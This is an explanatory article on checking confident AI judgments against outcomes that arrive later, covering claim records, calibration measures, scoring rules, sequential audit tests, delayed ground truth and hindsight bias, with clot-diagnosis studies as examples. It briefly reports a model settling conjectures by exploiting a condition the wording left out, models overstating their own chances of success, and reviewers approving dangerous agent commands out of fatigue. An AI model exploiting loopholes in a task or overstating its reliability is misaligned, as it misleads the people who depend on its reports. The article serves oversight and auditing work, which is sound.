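# Checking confident AI judgments against outcomes that arrive later

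## What it means to check a judgment after the fact

An after-the-fact check compares a judgment, and the confidence attached to it, with evidence that arrives later. Pathologists do this when they compare the diagnosis on a patient's chart with the autopsy findings. Weather forecasters do it when they compare the chances of rain they gave last month with the days it rained. AI systems now produce many judgments that can be checked this way, such as diagnoses, predictions of court rulings, forecasts of world events, and verdicts on whether code is safe to ship. Many come with high confidence, and the evidence may take days or years to arrive. By then people have usually acted on the judgment, and unless someone recorded it, nobody can work out how often such judgments were right.

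### One claim, from chart to count

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery that can be fatal and usually shows up on a CT scan. An AI system reads her chart and concludes, with 97% confidence, that she has no clot. The doctor sends her home without a scan.

The hospital decided beforehand that any judgment at 95% or above is a *confident claim*, so its software writes a *claim record* containing the conclusion, the 97%, the chart as the system received it, the model version, the date, and the rule for deciding later whether the claim was right. The hospital has to set the rule in advance because people could otherwise adjust it to fit the outcome. If the woman returns in five weeks with a clot in her leg, for example, they could disagree about whether the claim was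 wrong. Clinical researchers settle such questions beforehand. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, for a bedside checklist, defines failure as any clot in the lungs or deep veins that doctors have diagnosed by a three-month follow-up, so the leg clot would count against the claim under that rule. The follow-up must fall between day 84 and day 98.

The *delay* is the time between the claim and its answer. After six weeks the woman feels well, but a clot may still be found. Statisticians call such a case *censored*. On day 90 a nurse phones her and learns that another hospital found a lung clot on day 20. That scan is the *ground truth*, meaning the best available later evidence, but it can mislead. The clot may have formed on day 15, in which case the system was right when it assessed her. A small clot could also dissolve unnoticed, making a wrong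 claim look correct.

An *adjudicator*, who may be a person, a panel or a program, then rules on the claim. The arrival of the evidence and the ruling together make up the *resolution*. In *Risk Assessment Models for Venous Thromboembolism in Medical Inpatients*, three clinical experts ruled on every clot and every death without seeing the risk scores under study, so the scores could not influence them. Deaths are harder to judge. In *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with (Suspected) COVID-19*, two physicians ruled independently and attributed any sudden death to a clot unless they could confidently exclude one. Careful adjudicators mostly agree. In *Ambient Particulate Matter Air Pollution and Venous Thromboembolism*, local and central reviewers of possible clots agreed 97% of the time.

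A single wrong claim proves little, since a system that is right 97% of the time is wrong 3% of the time, so the hospital counts errors across many claims. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove right. Among 1,000 claims made at 97% confidence, a calibrated system makes about 30 errors. If the adjudicators find 60, the system was right 94% of the time, and doctors have been sending home twice as many people with clots as they thought. A *proper scoring rule* combines many such comparisons into one score, and a forecaster scores best on average by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. The count can mislead if the hospital hears only from patients who come back. This is *selective checking*, in which only some claims are resolved, and those were not chosen at random. A *random audit* avoids this by choosing claims to check at random,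 whether or not anyone suspects an error.

Finally, the hospital acts on the count. It might require a blood test before any rule-out, tell its doctors to read 97% as 94%, or stop using the system for this purpose.

Medical researchers already check simpler tools this way. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* (van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues, 2025) followed 748 patients of Dutch general practitioners for three months. The YEARS rule combines three questions with D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots. It ruled out a clot in 603 patients, but three of them turned out to have one. That is a failure rate of 0.5%, with an upper confidence limit of 1.57%, against an internationally accepted limit of 3%. All three were among the 134 patients with no warning signs and a D-dimer between 500 and 1,000 ng/mL, a group with a failure rate of 2.24%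 and an upper confidence limit of 6.9%. None of the other 469 turned out to have a clot. Two of the three missed clots were found because the general practitioner had referred the patient at the outset despite the rule.

The study has weaknesses that any such check is likely to share. The people who decided the final diagnosis knew the patients' symptoms and test results, and three uneventful months counted as proof that there had been no clot.

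### Where an AI system's confidence comes from

The 97% in the invented case could have several origins, and the claim record has to name the right one.

The simplest measure of confidence is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) presents a question with the model's earlier answer and asks for one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). This scale is too coarse for the hospital, because claims at 91% and 99% get the same label and a threshold of 95% can't separate them.

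Confidence can also come from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next one. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer (usually with a geometric mean, so that long answers aren't penalized) gives a confidence score without asking the model for one. That score measures how likely the model is to produce those words, not how likely they are to be true. It also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed across five models and four sets of questions and changed only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

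A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same answers in the small models it tested. This may be partly because the two measure different things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced stated confidence to an internal assessment that forms just after the answer and that token probabilities only partly explain. Neither number should be treated as the probability of being right until outcomes have confirmed it.

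AI judgments often express confidence through wording rather than a stated probability. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual volunteers hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The volunteers relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people rely even more on plain answers ("The answer is...") than on emphatic ones. Readers therefore treat a plain statement as a confident claim, and an organisation that wants to check such statements must decide in advance what probability to assign to them.

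AI agents, systems that can run code or send messages themselves, may express confidence by acting. An agent that deletes a file without asking has in effect claimed that the deletion is right. Whether an agent asks first is some evidence of its confidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But product settings also affect whether an agent asks. Newer users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces a change that replaced most approval requests on several plans with an automated check. When an agent has no occasion to ask, acting without asking is weak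 evidence of confidence, so the record of the claim should also include the settings.

### Why confident claims need the check most

When a system has low confidence in a judgment, people check it right away. If the system had put the woman's chance of being clot-free at 60%, the doctor would have ordered a scan and had an answer the same day. At 97%, she goes home, and only what happens to her later can show that the judgment was wrong. Later checks should focus on confident judgments even though doubtful ones are wrong more often, because people already look into the doubtful ones and the confident ones can make up most of the cases. In the Dutch study, YEARS cleared 81% of the patients.

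*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a study in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones but did not make better decisions as a result. It also describes a study in which the accuracy people had observed influenced them more than stated confidence did. The second result suggests that compiling a track record would change people's behaviour.

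Readers also cannot count on recognizing a confident error by how it looks. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) gathered 3,019 high-confidence answers from Apple's on-device model, which has about three billion parameters. Of these answers, 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 features a user can see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model five times and withholding the answer when the replies differed cut confident errors on factual questions from 57% to 5%, but the model then answered only 28% of those questions. The model is far weaker than the leading systems, so its error rates will not carry over to them, though the difficulty of telling fluent errors from fluent correct answers may carry over better.

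### Tests before release and review on the spot

Developers test a model before release on questions whose answers they already have. These tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only the cases someone chose, under the conditions of that time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes shifts in the data and situations absent from training as common once a system is in use. Clot rules show how much the setting matters. According to *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, failure rates ran from 1.81% to 5.13% among patients in hospitals and nursing homes, higher than in the other settings. In *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms*, which covered patients with an earlier thrombosis, three of 125 people whom doctors had cleared (2.4%) developed a clot within three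 months. That rate is nearly five times the Dutch figure, but with so few patients the interval runs from 0.8% to 6.8%. NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice" in its presentation of *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues.

Human review at the time of the claim is a different safeguard, and it depends on the reviewer's attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers each met one plainly dangerous command among the routine ones, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects,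 so they may have been more careless than developers at work. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer may have no more evidence than the system had. The doctor who reviews the system's decision to rule out a diagnosis sees the same chart, so agreement between them shows only that they read it the same way.

### Monitoring without known answers

Because outcomes are slow and costly to collect, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out, engineers have looked for ways to notice a failing model without them. A good example is D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) set out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. ("Labels" are known answers.)

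The idea is that many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases and to diverge on unfamiliar ones, so growing disagreement is a warning. D3M works in three stages:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a classifier whose last layer yields a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. Drawing from that range gives *K* variants of the model's predictions, and the average serves as the model in use.
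2. **Calibrate.** From held-out cases of the familiar kind, D3M repeatedly draws a batch of *m* cases. For each variant it computes the share of the *m* cases on which the variant and the model in use differ, and it keeps the largest of the *K* shares. Many rounds give a reference distribution of these maximum disagreement rates.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new cases, whose answers nobody knows yet. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the top α of the reference distribution, where α is the rate of false alarms the operator will tolerate, for example 10%.

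Nguyen and colleagues tried this on hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to later half-years. It lost little accuracy, and D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure only how much the inputs have changed raised many. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change more reliably as that share rose.

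D3M can thus tell a harmful change in the patients from a harmless one, months before outcomes are in. However, it assesses batches of patients, not individuals such as the woman with the suspected clot. It is also erratic on small batches. In a heart-disease test, it caught the deterioration 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and results varied widely between runs. It did much better on microscope slides of lymph nodes, at 89% with batches of 10 and 99% with batches of 50. Nguyen and colleagues state on the project's web page that the method does not work for classifiers that consist of a prompt to a language model, and a chart-reading system may well be one of those.

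A deeper limit is that the proofs assume the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common to methods that estimate performance without labels. Suppose a new virus makes clots more frequent in patients whose charts look the same as last year's. The inputs have not changed and the variants agree as much as before, but the 97% claims are now wrong more often. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) treats it as mathematically impossible to detect such a change from the inputs alone. In its tests of this situation, none of the substitute measures changed at all. Only outcomes can reveal this kind of failure, so a hospital could sensibly use D3M for early warning but would still need the day-90 phone call.

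### Four settings where the truth arrives late

How well this kind of check works depends on how long the outcome takes to arrive, how often it arrives at all, and how reliable it is. All three vary widely even within a field, and the comparison below is rough except for the Dutch clot study.

| Setting | Typical delay | Share of claims that ever resolve | Trustworthiness of the later truth |
|---|---|---|---|
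| Medicine | Days to months for a later diagnosis; until death for an autopsy | Nearly all when researchers follow every patient (748 of 753 for van Maanen and colleagues); far fewer in ordinary care | High for an autopsy or a clear scan; lower when an uneventful follow-up stands in for a test |
| Courts | Months to years; sometimes decades when a court reopens a case | Limited, since many disputes settle or end without a ruling | High on what the court decided; lower on what actually happened |
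| Forecasting | Known in advance, from days to years | Nearly all, if the question has clear wording | High, apart from disputes over wording |
| Software | Minutes for a crash; months or years for a hidden flaw | Uneven: failures surface, but a claim that code has no flaws may never resolve | High for a failure that engineers can reproduce; low for the mere absence of complaints |

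## Scoring confident claims once the answers arrive

Scoring a claim requires its stated confidence, *p*, and its outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the adjudicator ruled the claim right and 0 if not. All the usual measures start from these two numbers, but they differ greatly in how much a rare confident error changes the score, and in some it has little effect.

### Calibration and ranking

A system can be well calibrated even if its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

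The most common summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The auditor sorts the claims into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share right − average confidence|

Wide bins can hide the errors that an audit of confident claims is meant to find. Suppose a system makes 500 claims at 99% confidence, of which 488 are right (97.6%), and 500 at 91%, of which 462 are right (92.4%). It is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second. If both groups fall in the 90–100% bin, the average confidence and the share right are both 95%, so ECE is zero. A system can also reach a low ECE by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

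Another measure, AUROC, depends only on how claims rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Adding five points to every stated confidence doesn't change it. A high AUROC therefore helps someone decide which claims to check first, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate.

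### What a confident error costs

Proper scoring rules are applied to each claim separately and need no bins. The two standard ones are the *Brier score* and the *log score*. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that a claim is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The log score is −ln *p* for a right claim and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

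The Brier and log scores both reward a forecaster for stating the probability it believes. If a claim has a true probability *q* of being right, stating *p* instead of *q* raises the expected Brier penalty by (*p* − *q*)². It raises the expected log penalty by *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). Both increases are zero only when *p* equals *q*. The two scores penalize near-certain claims differently.

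| Stated confidence | Brier cost if right | Brier cost if wrong | Log cost if right | Log cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% increases the penalty for an error by about a fifth under the Brier score and doubles it under the log score. Beyond 99%, the Brier penalty is already near its maximum, while the log penalty rises by another 2.3 each time the stated chance of error falls tenfold. The log score better reflects the stakes for claims that people act on without checking, since someone who hears 99.9% will take fewer precautions than someone who hears 99%.

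With the log score, one wrong claim made with 100% confidence makes the average infinite, and one mistaken ruling by an adjudicator can outweigh hundreds of sound ones. Auditors can cap the stated confidence, for instance by scoring 100% as 99.9%, provided they set the cap before they see the results.

### Twelve errors where five were expected

Suppose a hospital has 500 resolved claims, all made at 99%, and 12 were wrong. A calibrated system would have made about five errors.

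The ratio of actual to expected errors is more useful here than the summary scores. The system made 2.4 times as many errors as its stated confidence implied, but the summary scores make this look harmless. ECE is 0.014. The Brier score is 0.0236, and it would have been 0.0234 if the stated confidence had always matched the system's 97.6% accuracy. The log score shows a larger difference, 0.120 against 0.113, but that wouldn't cause alarm either.

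Luck alone would rarely produce an excess this large. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the binomial probability of 12 or more errors in 500 is 0.0052, or about 1 in 190. This is good evidence that the system is overconfident, but weaker evidence of how overconfident it is. The 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 1.2%, which is close to the 1% the system claims, to about 4.2%.

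The hospital would have learned much less from a smaller audit. Three errors in 100 claims is a higher error rate than 12 in 500, but a calibrated system would make three or more errors in 100 claims about 8% of the time. The 1 in 190 figure also holds only if the hospital examined a single group of claims. If it had split its records into 20 groups of this size and reported the worst, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one group looked this bad by luck.

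### When no errors turn up

An auditor who finds no errors can only put an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With no errors in 300 claims, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims without an error, or about 4,700 claims in total if one of them is wrong.

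According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the same arithmetic for side effects that never appeared in a trial, since the drug may still cause them. In the Dutch clot study, none of the 469 lower-risk patients had a clot, which gives an upper limit of 0.64% for their clot rate.

This limits what anyone can verify about AI systems. A department that receives ten claims a day at 99.9% confidence needs ten months of claims without an error to support that figure. It must also wait for the last claims to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

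### Errors that come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent. AI errors are often correlated, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If a laboratory changes the units on a blood test and the model misreads them, every patient tested that week may get a wrong answer.

Survey statisticians account for clustering with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per cluster and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the 500 claims came from 25 hospital wards, 20 from each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 500 claims carry about as much information as 172 independent ones. The 12 errors then count as roughly four where 1.7 were expected. An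 excess that large happens by chance about one time in ten, so even this modest correlation reduces strong evidence to weak evidence.

Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Three thousand claims from a single year without an error are weak evidence against a fault that occurs rarely but affects hundreds of claims at once. An auditor should therefore record what claims have in common, such as the site, the week and the software that supplied the data.

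### Checking as results trickle in

Waiting for 500 resolved claims could leave a bad system running for months, so the people responsible will want to check the results as they come in. Ordinary significance tests hold false alarms to 5% only if the results are checked once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to eventually flag a sound system as faulty. But waiting can also hide errors. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) describe a weather forecaster who waits a full year before testing. If the forecasts were too high for six months and too low for the next six, the errors can cancel out, and the test can miss them.

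*Anytime-valid* tests remain correct however often the auditor checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the system. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at odds that are fair if the system is calibrated.

For claims at 99%, the auditor might bet that the real error rate is 3%. Each wrong claim then multiplies the auditor's money by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each right claim multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 1, so the auditor can expect no profit. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 times its starting amount. An auditor who stops at that point and declares the system overconfident will therefore be wrong about a calibrated system at most 5% of the time.

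In the example, 12 wrong claims and 488 right ones turn one unit into 3¹² × 0.98⁴⁸⁸, or about 25 (using the unrounded multiplier), which is above the threshold. This evidence is weaker than the 1 in 190 from the single test because the auditor is free to look at the results at any time. The result also depends on which error rate the auditor bets on. A bet on 5% would have ended with 0.44, a loss, because 12 errors in 500 is far below 5%. Some of the tests in Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by re-estimating the likely error rate after every result.

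Zhou and colleagues mainly look for weak spots hidden by a good average. Their auditor can choose each new case based on earlier results, and the test checks whether any group making up at least 5% of cases falls below a required accuracy. They tested a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. With the required accuracy set at 83%, an automated auditor that was not told the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a simulation with exam questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 cases.

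Passing such an audit means little if the auditor is poor at finding faults. In the same simulation, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a real weakness. The method also tests whether a model's accuracy meets a threshold rather than whether its confidence is calibrated, though the bet described above is the simplest version of the method, with the threshold set at 99%.

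Claims need stronger evidence when outcomes are delayed, because a hospital keeps making claims while earlier ones are pending, and outcomes that overlap in time may have a common cause. For forecasts that resolve *k* steps later, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) raises the evidence threshold from 1/*α* to *e* × ln(*k*)/*α*, where *α* is the tolerated rate of false alarms and *e* is about 2.718. For daily forecasts with a 90-day delay and an *α* of 5%, the threshold rises from 20 to about 245, so the 25 in the example would not be enough.

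### What delay does to the count

How long a claim takes to check often depends on the outcome. A missed clot may send the patient back within three weeks, but confirming that a clot was correctly ruled out takes the full 90 days.

In the earlier case, 60 of 1,000 claims made at 97% confidence were wrong. Suppose that by day 30 half of those errors have surfaced and no correct claims have been confirmed. An auditor who scores only the resolved claims that day finds 30 errors in 30 claims. An auditor who counts pending claims as right finds 30 errors in 1,000, exactly the 3% error rate implied by 97% confidence. Both rates differ from the final 6% because of the date of the audit.

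The simplest remedy is to score only claims old enough to have completed their follow-up, whether or not an answer came early. This is safe but slow, since the newest usable claim is always three months old. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can use more recent claims too. Suppose 1,000 claims have all reached day 30, and 30 of them proved wrong by then. Of the remaining 970, only 500 have reached day 90, and 16 of those proved wrong in the second period. The chance of a claim getting through the first period without an error is 970/1,000, and the chance for the second is 484/500. Multiplying them gives 0.939, an error rate of 6.1%, whereas counting 46 errors in 1,000 claims would give 4.6%. The method assumes that claims with shorter follow-up resemble the others, which would be false if, for example, the hospital changed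 the model halfway through.

Some errors never surface during the follow-up period. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to any record of AI claims that shows no errors. The rule of three accounts only for the number of claims, so its upper bound on the error rate is too low if the follow-up was short or the checking was not thorough.

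*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, April 2026) used a simulation to try to measure how evidence ages while outcomes are missing. The data covered 590,540 online card payments over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and Solozobov trained a simple fraud detector on the first 30 days. The evidence about the detector gets a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of decisions with known outcomes, the age of the latest outcomes, the detector's measured performance, and how closely current payments resemble the old ones. Solozobov treats the evidence as insufficient when the score is below 0.5.

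With no new outcomes and no change in the fraud, the simulated score was 0.51 after 30 days, 0.42 after 60 and 0.04 after 180. It fell below 0.5 at about day 32. When the link between payments and fraud was also changing, the score fell to 0.24 by day 60. These figures don't measure how long evidence stays useful, because Solozobov built in a steady decline by assuming the rate at which evidence goes stale, and the detector was weak enough that the score started close to 0.5.

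Solozobov also measured what monitoring misses when it doesn't use outcomes. Relabelling more and more fraudulent payments as legitimate lowered the score based on true outcomes to 0.008, but the score calculated without outcomes stayed at 0.294, the same as with no relabelling. Solozobov warns against extrapolating from the first outcomes to arrive, because fraud that customers report quickly may differ from fraud that takes months to confirm.

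### How overconfident language models are

Most evidence on language models' confidence comes from questions with known answers. This evidence shows what errors to expect, but it can't replace an organisation's own record of resolved claims.

The broadest recent test is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked each model to state a probability for its answers. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

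Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a strong pattern that the nine-point gap doesn't show. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% right. On reading questions from a college admission test, GPT-o3 was 76% confident and 98% right. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when the difficulty changes.

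Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts the age at which the person will die, and estimates the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities come from US life tables. The models' average stated confidence was 34% for the one-year margin, where the real probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%.

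The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5%, against a real probability of 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about half of GPT-o3's answers and 71% of DeepSeek-R1's. But it found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's, and that model was also well calibrated, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

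A calibration figure from one mix of cases will not hold for a harder mix, so a hospital cannot rely on a figure from a hospital with simpler patients. Rounding is a separate problem. On LifeEval, the non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and a model that rounds this way can hardly express the difference between 96% and 99%.

Small models can be far worse calibrated. The August 2026 audit of Apple's on-device model by Pandey and colleagues also measured calibration on 2,900 factual questions from two public test sets. The model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, and its ECE was about 70 percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.47, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as a detail about something that doesn't exist. Three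 other small models had ECEs between 54 and 65 points on the factual questions. The audit's program accepted only answers that matched the reference wording after minor clean-up, so it may have marked some right answers wrong. Pandey and colleagues put more weight on AUROC because, when confidence stays near 99%, a high ECE largely restates the error rate.

Scores vary among larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105, and was underconfident on all four types of question.

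The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several leading models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a much narrower task that involved judging a writer's age, and found that stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it for five of six models.

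The wording of the prompt also affects how much confidence a model reports, so an auditor who changes the prompt halfway through is in effect measuring something else. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to rate how likely each of four competing answers was to be right. The four ratings should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, they totaled 198% to 315% on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the same answers came from the user, the totals were 135% to 243%.

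*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a real after-the-fact check. In August 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in "one or two focused sessions", and to state a probability for each. The model then worked on them until September 1. The researchers removed 13 conjectures, eight because someone had already settled them and five because the wording was defective. In two of those five, the model had found an answer only by exploiting the fact that the question left out a condition.

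On the remaining 87 conjectures, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). If its probabilities had been right and the problems independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Its ranking of the conjectures was still useful in practice, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

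The gap would probably be smaller on problems that other people chose, because a model that picks the problems it expects to solve tends to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. The problems were also not independent, since one argument settled two of them and another settled three. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three models working as agents on computer tasks also overestimated their success rates, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

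Buyers can seldom look up a model's calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already score each answer, so developers would only have to record the model's confidence as well.

### Judging a case when the ending is known

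Every measure so far assumes the adjudicator's ruling is correct. But adjudicators usually know how the case ended, and knowing this changes how they see what came before.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated *hindsight bias* in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who were told that one outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than readers who were told nothing. This happened even when he asked the first group to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

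*Outcome bias* is a related error in judging the quality of a decision. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition, after being told that 8% of patients die from the operation. They rated the decision as better when the man survived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Because people were told the risk, hindsight about the odds cannot easily explain the difference.

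Both biases can distort an audit. A reviewer who knows that the woman's lung clot appeared on day 20 may reread her original chart, find a slightly fast pulse, and conclude that the clot was already there and the system should have caught it. The reviewer wouldn't notice the same pulse in a patient who stayed well. For the same reason, reviewers overlook careless reasoning when the outcome happens to be good.

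It helps to judge whether a claim was right separately from whether it was reasonable. The adjudicator can check the claim against the outcome without seeing the system's confidence or reasoning. A different reviewer can then use the claim record, with the outcome removed, to judge whether the claim was reasonable given the information the system had at the time. That reviewer should also receive cases that turned out well, because a reviewer who is sent only failures can infer the outcome.

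Under the betting test, a single bad outcome is weak evidence about a system's calibration, even if the patient dies. One error triples the evidence for a 3% error rate over a 1% rate, and about 54 correct claims in a row cancel that out. A single case can still reveal a fault that is visible without knowing the outcome. For example, the claim record might show that the system read another patient's blood test, which would be just as serious if the patient had stayed well.

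## Judgments that are never checked, and outcomes the judgment changes

A score computed from resolved claims describes the system only if those claims resemble the unresolved ones and did not alter the outcomes. Both conditions often fail. Doctors request autopsies for only some deaths, many legal disputes end before a judge rules, and a code change that a reviewer blocks never runs. When a doctor acts on a warning, the patient may stay well as a result, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

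### How complaints distort the count

Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 10,000 confident claims, of which 400 (4%) are wrong. The hospital checks a claim only when the patient complains or comes back, which happens for half of the wrong claims and 2% of the right ones. It therefore checks 200 wrong claims and 192 right ones, and 51% of the claims it checks are wrong. If it divides the 200 known errors by all 10,000 claims instead, it gets 2%, half the true rate. Waiting for more complaints would narrow the confidence intervals around both figures but bring neither figure closer to 4%.

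A random audit avoids the problem. If staff pick 500 of the 10,000 claims at random and investigate each one, they should find about 20 errors, a rate of 4% with a 95% interval from about 2.5% to 6.1%.

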